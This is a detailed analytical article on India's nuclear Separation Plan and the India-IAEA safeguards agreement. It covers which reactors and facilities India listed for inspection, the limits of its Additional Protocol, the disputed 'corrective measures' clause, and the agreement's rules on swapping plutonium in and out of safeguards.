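| Tarapur reprocessing plant | Inspection in "campaign" mode after 2010 | Present as a storage site |
| Used-fuel pools at Tarapur and in Rajasthan | Both available between 2006 and 2009 | Tarapur pool present since December 2012; no separate entry for Rajasthan |
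| Three heavy-water plants | Civilian, but no inspection | Absent |
| Enrichment plants | No mention | Absent |

CIRUS was the most awkward case because India had promised its suppliers to use the reactor peacefully and could hardly call it military. But CIRUS stood in the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay, so inspecting it would have brought the IAEA into India's main nuclear research site. India avoided both problems by closing the reactor. It handled Apsara, another reactor at Trombay, in a similar way, offering to move the fuel off the site so that inspectors would not have to enter.

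Dhruva, the other reactor that made plutonium for weapons, kept operating. In 2023 the IAEA listed one inspected research reactor in Israel, two in Pakistan and none in India.

In "campaign" mode, inspectors monitor a reprocessing plant only during runs that use inspected fuel. Between those runs, India could use the plant for other fuel unobserved. This suits a country with few plants, but inspectors have to confirm at the start and end of each run that no material has crossed from one use to the other.

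India also called some facilities civilian without offering them for inspection. They included nine research institutions, among them a cancer hospital and an institute of mathematics, where there would have been little to inspect. There was more reason to inspect the heavy-water plants, because heavy water lets a reactor make plutonium from natural uranium. India described these plants as not relevant to safeguards, although in 1977 it had accepted safeguards on heavy water from the Soviet Union.

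### The dispute over the breeders

Washington wanted the breeders inspected because they could serve both civilian and military purposes, and India refused, Dawn reported the day after the two leaders met in New Delhi. India's atomic energy establishment had resisted publicly, and in February 2006 Anil Kakodkar, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, told a newspaper that the breeders had to stay off the civilian list for the sake of both long-term energy security and the nuclear deterrent.

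The Separation Plan, published a few weeks later, did not cite the deterrent as a reason for excluding the breeder reactors. The government wrote that it was "not in a position to accept safeguards" on the 500-megawatt prototype or the smaller test reactor because breeder technology was still at the research stage and would take time to mature.

This reason was weak, because research reactors are among the facilities that the IAEA inspects most widely. Its list for 2023 includes Joyo and Monju, Japan's experimental and prototype fast reactors. Inspections may slow research or expose designs, but evidently they do not prevent it. The government also wrote in the same plan that its test breeder had run for 20 years and "achieved all technology objectives". Kakodkar's explanation is more convincing, though it was also more likely to alarm the U.S. Congress.

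India promised the United States that it would place all future civilian power reactors, including civilian breeders, under safeguards. But it kept "the sole right" to determine which reactors were civilian, so the promise does not oblige it to open any particular breeder to inspection.

### How far the choice was India's alone

India chose each facility, but it could not offer as few as it liked, because Congress and the supplier countries still had to approve the trade. India made the plan conditional on "reciprocal actions by the US", and its first stated principle was that the separation should be credible. If it had offered only the six reactors with foreign suppliers, it would have conceded nothing new, and the Bush administration would have had little to show Congress.

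It is harder to say how much more India needed to offer. Washington eventually accepted a list with no breeder, enrichment plant or working research reactor. It apparently influenced how many power reactors India listed, but did not get India to include the facilities closest to the weapons programme. Singh's government also had a domestic reason to hold firm, because the scientists who ran the programme could have told parliament that the deal endangered it.

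The IAEA had no part in selecting the facilities. Its secretariat explained in a note on the draft safeguards agreement, which Rediff published in 2008, that the text would serve at India's request as an "umbrella agreement" covering any facility India chose to notify to the agency. The Board therefore approved the terms of inspection in August 2008, but not a list of facilities.

India still opened more facilities to inspection than the recognised nuclear-weapon states. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) counts 16 facilities in India on the IAEA's list for 2022, and ten in all five of those states combined. The comparison somewhat overstates India's openness, because the United States and Britain make all their civilian facilities eligible and the IAEA selects only a few, whereas India decides which of its facilities are eligible.

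### The growth of the Annex

The Annex, the list of facilities attached to the safeguards agreement, was empty when India signed in February 2009. It was still empty when the agreement took effect in May. India adds a facility by writing to the IAEA, and the facility comes under the agreement on the day the letter arrives. The first letter arrived in October. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) gives the date of each notification up to August 2020:

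| Notification received | Facilities | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2009 | Six fuel plants at Hyderabad; Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 and Kudankulam 1–2 | 12 |
| 19 October 2009 | Rajasthan 5–6 | 14 |
| 9 March 2010 | Rajasthan 3–4 | 16 |
| 3 December 2010 | Kakrapar 1–2 | 18 |
| 11 December 2012 | Used-fuel store at Tarapur | 19 |
| 11 March 2014 | Nuclear material store at Tarapur | 20 |
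| 12 December 2014 | Narora 1–2 | 22 |
| 11 September 2017 | Kakrapar 3–4 | 24 |
| 7 May 2018 | Kudankulam 3–4 | 26 |
| 23 December 2019 | Rajasthan 7–8 | 28 |
| 13 August 2020 | Fuel plant at Kota, Rajasthan | 29 |

The 29 entries are 20 power reactors and nine fuel and storage facilities. India listed the last of the 14 promised reactors in December 2014, the final month of its timetable. It listed some of the fuel facilities later, and the Tarapur storage pool three years after the planned date.

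Since 2014 India has listed more reactors for inspection than the original 14. It had to list Kudankulam 3 and 4 because Russia could supply them only for inspected use. It also listed the reactors at Kakrapar and the new pair in Rajasthan, although these are Indian designs and no reactor supplier could insist on inspection.

But India also needed uranium for its reactors. The Central Electricity Authority's *Workshop on the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026) describes uranium concentrate for inspected reactors as the only thing that India's nuclear fuel industry has to import. A new reactor outside the Annex would have to share the limited domestic supply with the eight excluded reactors and the weapons programme, so India still has a reason to open new reactors to inspection, long after it obtained the NSG waiver.

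On 13 January 2023 the IAEA published its twelfth addendum to the agreement, which made another addition to the Annex. In September 2025 the agency's page for the *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* showed no later addendum. The addition was probably Kudankulam 5 and 6, which were missing from the 2020 Annex but are among the facilities the IAEA listed for 2023. That would bring the Annex to 31 entries, including 22 power reactors.

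The IAEA's annual tables show a much smaller number because the agency counts most twin reactors as one facility. This is why Hiroshima for Global Peace reports only eleven Indian power reactors under inspection.

### What is inside and outside now

India had 24 operating power reactors in December 2025, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Power Plants and Projects in the Country* (2025). This count leaves out Rajasthan 1, which is on the Annex but in extended shutdown. Sixteen of the 24 are on the Annex, and the other eight are the ones India excluded in 2006.

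The inspected share of capacity has grown nonetheless. Daily Excelsior's *India’s nuclear plants generated 56,681 MU of power in 2024-25* reports that in March 2026 a minister gave total capacity as 8,780 megawatts. The eight uninspected reactors account for 2,400 megawatts, so inspectors now cover about 73 per cent. India predicted in the Separation Plan that the share would rise as it added reactors through international cooperation, and it can keep rising even if India never opens any of those eight to inspection.

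There is no complete official count of the other facilities. In 2018 a member of parliament asked how many nuclear facilities were under safeguards and how many were not. The government replied that 26 were under safeguards (Department of Atomic Energy, *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*, 2018). It listed the rest as eight operating power plants, four under construction and "all other nuclear facilities", for which it gave no number. That last group includes the weapons complex, so the government was unlikely to give a precise count.

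A reactor that is not under safeguards during construction may still be placed under them later. India listed Rajasthan 7 and 8, two of the four unfinished plants in the 2018 reply, for safeguards a year later. In 2026, according to Eastern Mirror's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity*, nine reactors were being built, excluding the prototype breeder. Five of these are already under safeguards, four at Kudankulam and one in Rajasthan.

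India can list a reactor for inspection years before the reactor contains any fuel. World Nuclear News' *Key AERB approval issued for Kudankulam 5 and 6* reports that India received permission to install the major equipment at those two reactors only on 1 May 2026.

The remaining four are Indian-designed reactors, two at Gorakhpur in the northern state of Haryana and two at Kaiga. The Kaiga pair will test the rule about strategic hubs, because the four older reactors there are closed to inspectors. If India lists the new pair for inspection, Kaiga will become a mixed site like Tarapur.

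### The breeder starts up

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor started up on 6 April 2026 without IAEA inspectors, as India had decided 20 years earlier.

The official reason for excluding the prototype breeder reactor from inspection has weakened. In 2006 the government described the breeder programme as research and development. By March 2026 the minister was counting the prototype among the reactors that would add to India's generating capacity. India now treats it as a power station as well as an experiment, although a first start-up does not make the technology mature and the reactor may need years to run reliably.

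India has not broken a promise by keeping the prototype breeder closed to inspectors, because the Separation Plan set no date or technical milestone for ending the exclusion. The undertaking on future breeders covers only those that India decides to call civilian, and the rule about strategic hubs could keep any reactor at Kalpakkam off the list. Inspection would also restrict what India could do with the breeder's plutonium, which is a good reason to expect the prototype to stay closed.

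### Private operators under the SHANTI Act

The balance between inspected and uninspected reactors will depend mainly on those India has yet to classify. In March 2026 the government planned to add 18 reactors with a total capacity of 13,600 megawatts: the nine under construction, the prototype breeder and eight in preparation. Twelve of these, not counting the breeder, were not on any published version of the Annex. They have a combined capacity of about 8,400 megawatts. The uninspected share of India's nuclear capacity will fall to about 13 per cent if India lists all twelve, and will be about half if it lists none. India is very unlikely to list none because it is short of uranium, but nothing in the Separation Plan rules this out.

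The SHANTI Act of December 2025 opens nuclear power to private companies, which will probably own some later reactors. Oak and Budhwar (2026) explain in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* that any company incorporated in India can apply for a licence. At the workshop on 17 April 2026, officials were still waiting for the notification that would bring the Act into force.

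Under the licensing rules that Oak and Budhwar describe, the government still decides which facilities are open to inspection. Only India can notify the IAEA of a facility under the safeguards agreement, so a company that wanted its reactor inspected would have to ask the government to list it. The government would presumably also decide whether to list a reactor whose owner did not want inspections.

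Most private reactors will probably be listed in the Annex for commercial reasons. A company that buys a foreign reactor will have to accept inspection as a condition of the sale. One that builds an Indian design will still want access to imported uranium, since a nuclear plant may run for 60 years and lenders will ask where the fuel will come from. Speakers at the Central Electricity Authority's workshop thought investors would need a reserve of about 20 years' fuel for a plant. India could hardly promise that from its own mines while also supplying the uninspected reactors.

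Private ownership, however, does not make a reactor civilian in the sense of the Separation Plan. The Act gives the central government sole responsibility for the custody and reprocessing of used fuel and for accounting for fissile material, so the plutonium in a private reactor's fuel will pass to the state. Inspectors can follow that plutonium if the reactor is on the Annex, but they could not if a company ran a small Indian reactor on Indian uranium and the government left it off the Annex.

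The Act also covers enrichment, which India left out of the Separation Plan. According to the Central Electricity Authority, licensed companies will be able to enrich uranium up to a threshold, and only the state may enrich it further. India has never offered an enrichment plant for inspection. A private plant making fuel for power stations would be the easiest for India to open to inspectors, because its stated purpose would be commercial and it could be built far from any strategic hub.

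## What the safeguards agreement requires of India and the IAEA

Once India lists a facility for inspection, it takes on duties that it cannot end unilaterally. The safeguards agreement, a 130-paragraph document that the IAEA published in May 2009 as INFCIRC/754, sets out these duties. In paragraph 1 India undertakes not to use anything under the agreement for a nuclear weapon, for "any other military purpose" or for a nuclear explosive of any kind. This rules out using these items for warheads, submarine fuel or another "peaceful" explosion like the one in 1974. In paragraph 2 the IAEA undertakes to apply safeguards to ensure this, "as far as it is able".

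### How a facility enters

Under paragraphs 13, 14 and 17, a facility new to inspection enters in four steps:

1. India determines that the conditions for the agreement's objective are in place, and files a Declaration of its civilian nuclear facilities.
2. India writes to the IAEA to offer a particular facility, "on the basis of its sole determination".
3. The facility joins the Annex on the day the letter arrives.
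4. Within four weeks, India sends a list of all the nuclear material there.

The Declaration does not by itself place any facility under inspection, and India may later offer facilities that the Declaration left out. Only enrichment plants need the IAEA's agreement to enter the Annex. Under paragraph 86, India and the IAEA must first agree on how to inspect such a plant.

India could also delay the first step. Rust (2008), in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards*, pointed out that India could keep its home-built reactors closed to inspectors until it was satisfied with its fuel supply. Rust, who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, thought the suppliers should clear this up before granting any exemption. They granted the exemption without doing so, and India sent its first letter five months after the agreement took effect.

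### How inspection follows the material

Paragraph 11 covers material as well as facilities, because inspecting a reactor would achieve little if India could remove the used fuel and use it freely. If India loads a listed reactor with uranium from its own mines, on which no supplier has a claim, the agreement covers both the uranium and the plutonium that forms in it. If India then uses that plutonium in a breeder reactor, the agreement also covers the plutonium that the breeder makes from it, and so on through all "subsequent generations".

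The agreement also covers anything a supplier sold to India on condition of safeguards, wherever it goes. India must report the arrival of these imports within four weeks.

The material may then go to a place India has not listed. Under paragraph 11(f), any facility or other location in India comes under inspection while it processes, uses or stores such material. India must notify the IAEA before the move, and paragraph 34 allows the move only after the IAEA has confirmed its arrangements for inspecting the new place. India's "sole determination" therefore covers where the material goes but not whether it is inspected there. Inspectors lose access to an unlisted place when the material leaves, which matters most at reprocessing plants.

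India has to report each move itself. The IAEA guards against false reports by keeping its own accounts. If a reactor has discharged more fuel than inspectors can find in the storage pool, they will know that some is missing, though not where it went.

On request, India can exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards: up to one kilogram of plutonium (well short of the amount needed for a bomb), ten tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium at any one time.

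### From design review to special inspections

When India lists a reactor, the IAEA first reviews its design, only to make sure that safeguards will work there, and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If India considers some drawings sensitive, inspectors must study them in India and leave them there. Inspectors can then visit the plant to check that it matches the design. One visit should, if possible, come just before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction.

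From then on, India must keep two sets of records in English and retain them for at least two years. The accounting records show how much nuclear material the facility received, held and sent away. The operating records show how India ran the facility, including the refuelling schedule, which is the best sign of whether a reactor is making electricity or weapon-grade plutonium. India bases its regular reports to the IAEA on both sets. It must also report without delay if an accident damages material under safeguards, or if more goes missing than the facility normally loses.

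On routine inspections, inspectors audit these records, measure and sample the material, and check the plant's instruments and operations. They may not operate anything themselves or direct the staff.

The IAEA can carry out a special inspection if a report gives grounds for one or if something unforeseen requires immediate action. It informs its Board afterwards and does not need permission first. Special inspections, like routine ones, are limited to the items that the agreement covers. An inspector who suspected that material was being diverted at an uninspected reactor such as Dhruva could not use a special inspection to get in, unless material already under safeguards had gone there.

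The number of reports and inspections depends on the kind of facility and on how much material it handles, which the agreement measures in a special unit, the effective kilogram:

| Facility | Routine reports a year | Routine inspections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 to 12 | None up to 1 effective kilogram, rising to 12 a year at 60; access at all times above 60 |
| Reprocessing plant | 12 | Two a year up to 5 effective kilograms of yearly throughput; access at all times above 5 |
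| Fuel fabrication plant | 12 | Two a year up to 5 effective kilograms; access at all times above 5 |
| Sealed store of natural uranium or thorium | 2 | One a year |

### Access to a 220-megawatt reactor

The effective kilogram weights nuclear material roughly by its usefulness in a weapon. Paragraph 115 gives the conversions:

- For plutonium, count the full weight in kilograms.
- For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, multiply the weight by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.81, and a kilogram at 4 per cent as only 0.0016.
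- For uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which includes natural uranium, multiply by 0.0001. A tonne counts as 0.1.
- For thorium, and for uranium at or below 0.5 per cent, multiply by 0.00005.

For a reactor, paragraph 67 uses the largest of three values: the facility's inventory, the material that passes through it in a year, and the most plutonium or other weapon-usable material it could make in a year. Most of the Indian-built reactors listed in the Annex are 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors.

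The agreement defines throughput at full capacity. If the reactor converts about 30 per cent of its heat to electricity, which is typical, it needs about 730 megawatts of heat to produce 220 megawatts of electricity, or 268,000 megawatt-days of heat a year. Rajaraman's figure for this type of reactor is 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne, so it needs about 40 tonnes of natural uranium a year, which is only 4 effective kilograms.

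The initial inventory is not much larger. If the core holds 50 tonnes of fresh uranium, a little over a year's supply, it counts as 5 effective kilograms. The result hardly depends on this assumption, because the reactor would need more than 600 tonnes of natural uranium to exceed 60 effective kilograms. During the fuel shortage, all of India's power stations together needed only about 430 tonnes a year.

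The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) that India's eight uninspected heavy-water reactors, with a total capacity of 2,350 megawatts, could make about 1,250 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, a 220-megawatt reactor could make about 117 kilograms a year (1,250 × 220 ÷ 2,350).

| Value | Amount | Effective kilograms | Routine inspections it would allow alone |
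|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory at first loading | 50 tonnes of natural uranium (assumed) | 5 | 1 a year |
| Yearly throughput | 40 tonnes of natural uranium | 4 | 1 a year |
| Yearly plutonium production | 117 kilograms | 117 | Access at all times |

Annual plutonium production is therefore the value that determines the inspectors' rights, and it gives them access at all times. At the same ratio of production to power, a heavy-water reactor passes 60 effective kilograms at about 113 megawatts, roughly half the size of this one. After a few years, the plutonium in the used fuel on site will exceed a year's production, so the inventory will become the largest value, but the inspectors' rights will stay the same.

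Where the IAEA has a right of access at all times, it may arrive without advance notice, but only as far as effective safeguards require and under procedures agreed with India. This right does not mean that an inspector is always on site. Paragraph 57 requires the IAEA to keep the number, length and intensity of visits to the minimum, but paragraph 68 requires it to consider India's ability to reprocess used fuel, which is a reason to visit more often.

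*Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Haniffa, 2008) reproduces an estimate by the IAEA's secretariat that safeguarding one new facility would cost about 1.2 million euros in the first year. India and the IAEA each pay their own expenses, so the IAEA bears most of the cost of inspections.

### Why India cannot take a facility back

Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA have "jointly determined" that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. India would have to dismantle or permanently disable a reactor to end safeguards on it, and could not end them by reclassifying the reactor as military.

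The agreement's safeguards on nuclear material can end in several ways. India can return the material to the country that supplied it, after separating out any plutonium made in it, or send it to another country that will keep it under safeguards. India can also use it up or dilute it beyond recovery. With the IAEA's agreement, India can replace it with other material, which then comes under safeguards.

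The agreement has no end date and no withdrawal clause. Under paragraph 109, it stays in force until safeguards have ended on every item or until India and the IAEA agree to end it. This makes it legally harder to leave than the NPT, which India has refused to join since 1968 because it considers the treaty an unequal burden. NPT members can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests.

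### "Corrective measures" after a fuel cut-off

India's government had promised its parliament a remedy if foreign suppliers stopped delivering fuel, as the United States had done at Tarapur. The agreement's preamble therefore notes that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies fail, but the agreement does not define those measures. The preamble also describes access to the world fuel market as "an essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards.

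In March 2006, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh presented permanent safeguards and corrective measures as two halves of one arrangement. That August, he told parliament that India would have "a right" to take corrective measures. Many listeners could reasonably have understood that inspections would last only as long as the fuel supply.

The United States took the opposite position. Rust explains that American law required safeguards to continue for as long as the equipment was in use and the material had not been consumed, even if the United States cut off fuel in response to an Indian nuclear test. Rust thought the text left room for India to demand the removal of some facilities from safeguards, and blamed both governments for avoiding a clear answer that their critics could use against them.

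The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, addressed the Board on 1 August 2008. Chellaney's *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* quotes him as saying that the agreement was of indefinite duration and that safeguards could end only under its own provisions. He described the preamble as "contextual background". But he also said that the agreement, like all others, was subject to the general rules of international law. According to Rust, he mentioned the principle of *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a treaty duty can lapse if the circumstances in which a state accepted it change fundamentally.

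The text supports the American reading much better than the Indian one. Paragraph 32 makes no exception for a reactor that has lost its fuel supply. Among the numbered paragraphs, 52(c) comes closest to the subject. It requires India to report to the IAEA if a breach of a supply arrangement disrupts a listed facility, but it includes no right to withdraw the facility, though it would have been an obvious place for one if the negotiators had agreed on it.

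Chellaney, who criticised the deal because he thought India had given up its only defence against a cut-off, reached the same conclusion. His argument that "may" instead of "shall" shows that India has no entitlement is weak, because "may" is the usual word for giving someone a right. His better argument is that a preamble explains an agreement and cannot by itself create a right that the numbered paragraphs leave out.

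India's best legal argument would be a change of circumstances. Under the standard statement of that rule, in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the old circumstances must have been "an essential basis" of the parties' consent. The safeguards agreement's preamble uses the same words, probably on purpose. However, the convention also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and the same sentence of the preamble shows that they foresaw this one. India would find it hard to rely on only the part of that sentence that supports its case.

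Chellaney also considers a narrower way for India to end safeguards. Paragraph 29 refers to GOV/1621, a 1973 Board decision on how long safeguards should last. He cites two legal papers that might allow India to withdraw its eight home-built reactors if it first removed all their foreign fuel. He doubts this would work, and paragraph 32 suggests he is right, since it applies to any facility listed in the Annex, whoever built or fuelled it.

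The phrase "corrective measures" can have a meaning even if it doesn't include a right to end inspections. India could draw on its fuel reserve, buy fuel from another country, load its own uranium into the listed reactors or stop listing new ones. All of these would help keep reactors running, and none needs the IAEA's consent.

India's past behaviour also suggests that inspections would continue. India did not expel the inspectors after the United States stopped supplying Tarapur. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* record an exchange of letters in February 1994 that kept safeguards on the nuclear material from the old American agreement. A much larger cut-off after a nuclear test would put more pressure on an Indian government, so Tarapur is only modest evidence of how it would respond.

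### If the IAEA suspects a breach

If India removed a reactor from inspection, the Board could find India in non-compliance under paragraph 103 and would then have to call on it to remedy the non-compliance "forthwith". If India failed to do so within a reasonable time, the Board could use the measures in Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, such as suspending technical assistance, asking for the return of material the agency had provided, or suspending India's rights as a member. Article XII.C also provides for reports to the UN Security Council, as happened with Iran, though the IAEA cannot force its way into a reactor.

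India has some protection at an earlier stage, because paragraph 106 requires the IAEA to give it an opportunity to explain any question that arises before drawing conclusions. There is no time limit for the explanation. A state that had taken plutonium would benefit from delay, but the clause only holds back the IAEA's conclusions and doesn't stop it from sending inspectors in the meantime.

India can ask the Board to consider any dispute over what the agreement means, but the agreement provides for no outside arbitrator. Chellaney saw this as a danger because the Board is a group of governments and open to political pressure. The IAEA's factsheet lists India as permanently represented on the Board, so India would be present when the Board considered a dispute, though it could not block a majority.

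### India's Additional Protocol

The agreement gives inspectors no way to look for activities that India has not reported. In other countries, the IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol serves that purpose. India has its own version, which has very little in common with the model. It signed this version in May 2009 and brought it into force on 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014).

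| Measure | IAEA's model | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on nuclear exports | Yes | Yes | Yes, in limited form |
| Reports on uranium mining, nuclear imports and fuel research | Yes | Yes, except where national security is at stake | No |
| Inspectors' access to undeclared sites, with environmental sampling | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Multiple-entry visas, and data sent directly from monitoring equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

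The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 30 reporting duties in the model Additional Protocol but only one new duty in India's version. India must report exports to states without nuclear weapons if they exceed ten tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium a year. *India and the Additional Protocol* (Varadarajan 2009), by a journalist who had obtained the text, describes the duty as covering India's nuclear exports in general. On either account, India does not have to report anything about its nuclear activities at home.

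The direct data links let the IAEA receive readings in real time from its equipment in listed facilities, without sending inspectors to collect them. Varadarajan expected this to reduce the number of visits over time, saving money for both sides.

According to Varadarajan, an Indian delegate had helped make such a limited protocol possible a dozen years earlier by proposing the wording in the model's foreword that lets states outside the NPT accept only the measures they are "prepared to accept". Crail reports in *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* that India sent the IAEA a list of the measures it would accept in September 2008. India also added a clause to prevent the protocol from interfering with its uninspected work.

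Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) quotes a leaked American cable of February 2009, in which diplomats wrote that India's draft additional protocol was weaker than those of Russia and China, until then the weakest among the nuclear-weapon states. Varadarajan explains that Russia and China must at least report where they mine, enrich or reprocess on behalf of a state without nuclear weapons. A reader posted another passage from the cable below the article, in which the diplomats reported that IAEA officials had put a lot of work into a fuller text and felt they had wasted their time.

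The Board's members received the protocol on a Thursday and approved it without a vote the following Tuesday, 3 March 2009. The IAEA's *Record of the 1230th Meeting* (2009) shows that Switzerland and Ireland complained about the short notice. ElBaradei replied that the Board was free to postpone its decision, but nobody proposed doing so.

In the comments on the Arms Control Law article, Robert Kelley, an analyst who had written about a possible new Indian enrichment site, called the protocol a "sham". Another reader, signing as Marianne, replied that the model is meant for finding undeclared nuclear material in countries that have promised to have none. India has never promised that, so looking for such material there would make no sense.

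She is right about the search for secret sites, but the model has other uses. Reports on imports, mining and civilian research would have given inspectors a fuller picture of the programme around the listed facilities. The American protocol shows that a state with nuclear weapons can accept most of the model and make an exception for its military secrets. India could have done the same but chose not to, and no government required a stronger text before approving the trade.

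### What the IAEA can conclude each year

The IAEA publishes its conclusions about each group of states once a year. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states. It concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for 75 of them, all of which had both full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol. For another 61 with the same two agreements, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

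For India, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only the items under safeguards. If the conclusion is correct, India has not taken plutonium from the listed reactors for weapons or moved imported uranium into its uninspected reactors.

Under the agreement, the IAEA cannot tell a foreign government how much plutonium India's uninspected reactors have made, whether India has built another enrichment plant, or whether its arsenal is growing. If inspectors learned of a tonne of plutonium that did not appear in their accounts, it would be evidence of a serious violation in Japan, which has full-scope safeguards, but in India it might be evidence only that the uninspected part of the programme was working as planned.

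Paragraph 8 bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns in India, except for summarised lists of the items under safeguards and anything else that the Board and the states concerned agree to release. Other governments therefore have to trust the agency's conclusion without seeing the records or the inspectors' reports on individual reactors.

### Too much freedom or too many duties

Critics abroad thought India had kept too much freedom, while critics at home thought it had accepted too many duties. Kelley wrote that India had "completely outwitted" the IAEA and that rewarding it this way put the NPT in trouble. According to the leaked cable, Vilmos Cserveny, a senior IAEA official, admitted that some would call the document a "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol" but saw it as a step towards bringing India into the nonproliferation mainstream.

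Chellaney argued from the other side in 2008, before the protocol existed, that India's commitments were now close to those of a state without nuclear weapons. He contrasted India's permanent inspections with the revocable ones that the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted. Singh had promised parliament that India would take on the same obligations as the United States and would "never accept discrimination". Ramachandran had reported in 2005 that India's atomic energy department found the promised commitments hard to meet.

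He was largely right about the listed facilities. A reactor at Narora is under permanent inspection, and its plutonium stays under safeguards through every later use. No nuclear-weapon state has accepted these terms for its whole list of civilian plants, so India's acceptance of them fits poorly with its old demand for equal treatment.

But Chellaney exaggerated when he wrote that India had put its "entire civilian nuclear programme" under inspection. His count of 35 facilities included a dozen that India had called civilian but had not offered for safeguards. He also regarded special inspections and early design reviews as tools for finding secret activities, though under this agreement they apply only to items it covers and to places about to receive them. And he expected India's Additional Protocol to follow the IAEA's model because the Hyde Act appeared to require it, but seven months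 later India avoided nearly all of the model's provisions.

The foreign critics' complaint is stronger than Chellaney's on what inspectors can learn, but weaker on what India can do with a reactor once it is on the list.

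## How inspected facilities can help uninspected ones

A reactor under inspection can still help a weapons programme. India could lawfully remove some of its plutonium from inspection under clauses of the safeguards agreement that let it swap or mix material. It could also run the reactor on imported uranium and keep more of its own for uninspected facilities. A better-drafted agreement could stop the swaps, but India breaks no rule by using its own uranium in uninspected facilities.

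In March 2006, the Congressional Research Service (2006) told Congress that only full-scope safeguards could give assurance that nuclear trade would not add to India's capacity to make weapons. It wrote that the Bush administration appeared to be asking Congress to accept less.

### Three streams instead of two

Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, published in 2016, dispute the common assumption that the Separation Plan sorted India's facilities neatly into civilian and military ones. They count three groups, or streams:

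| Stream | Main facilities | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, inspected | The power reactors, fuel plants and stores on the Annex | Permanent |
| Civilian, uninspected | Eight power reactors, the breeders, the heavy-water plants and most reprocessing plants | Only while a facility holds safeguarded material |
| Military | The Dhruva reactor, the enrichment plant at Rattehalli in the south, the weapons laboratories | None |

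In *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, Ahmed (2017), a Pakistani scholar at Harvard, argues that nobody outside India can confirm that material in the middle stream will stay out of weapons, whatever its stated purpose. Used fuel from an inspected reactor can also enter this stream for reprocessing, and inspectors then have only temporary access.

India had wanted to use temporary inspection much more widely. According to Sokolski, it at first insisted that inspectors enter the eight newly offered power reactors only while the reactors held foreign fuel. IAEA officials resisted because other countries might demand the same. India gave way, and those reactors are now under permanent inspection, but the agreement still allows temporary inspection at places India has not listed.

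In *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive*, Carlson (2015), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, contrasts this with the voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states. He writes that the five may not use safeguarded material in uninspected facilities, or uninspected material in safeguarded ones. He finds India's greater freedom especially worrying because India still produces material for weapons. The comparison is a little hard on India, though, because the nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from safeguards altogether under stated conditions, so they have less need for a clause on swaps.

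### A plutonium swap with numbers

Paragraph 30(d) of the agreement, in the text published by the IAEA, lets India take nuclear material out of safeguards if it puts other material in. It sets these conditions:

- The IAEA must agree to the swap.
- The substitute must be the same element and must not already be under safeguards.
- It must contain at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes, with an allowance for processing losses. For plutonium these are, in the usual sense of the term, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241.
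- Those isotopes must make up a similar or greater share of the element.

Suppose India wants to free 100 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium and offers plutonium from its uninspected power reactors in exchange. Fissionable isotopes would typically make up 94 per cent of the weapon-grade plutonium and 74 per cent of the reactor plutonium. To match the 94 kilograms of fissionable isotopes in the weapon-grade plutonium, India must offer 94 ÷ 0.74, or about 127 kilograms, of reactor plutonium. It can easily supply that much, but the offer fails on quality because a fissionable share of 74 per cent is not similar to one of 94 per cent.

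| India takes out | India puts in | Weight | Quality | Effect on India's uninspected stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg weapon-grade | 127 kg reactor-grade | Passes | Fails | None, because the rule forbids the swap |
| 100 kg reactor-grade | 100 kg reactor-grade | Passes | Passes | No change in quantity or quality |
| 100 kg reactor-grade | 79 kg weapon-grade | Passes | Passes | India loses weapon-grade plutonium |

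The News International's *India's commitments*, a Pakistani opinion piece, claims that India may exchange reactor-grade plutonium for weapon-grade because the IAEA considers only weight. The quality condition rules this out. The article also says India is "most likely doing so" but gives no evidence.

The word "similar" leaves some room for argument. An Australian government paper, *Plutonium isotopics*, puts the lower limit of reactor-grade plutonium at 19 per cent plutonium-240, while weapon-grade has less than 7 per cent. India could offer material between these limits and argue that it was similar enough. *Plutonium isotopics* favours stricter treatment of plutonium near weapon grade, which would help here. For now the decision rests with the IAEA, which can refuse.

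Even an equal swap could be useful to India, because neither the weight nor the quality condition mentions the material's chemical form. On a literal reading, India could offer plutonium still in used fuel and take out the same amount of already separated plutonium. It would gain no plutonium but would avoid having to reprocess the fuel.

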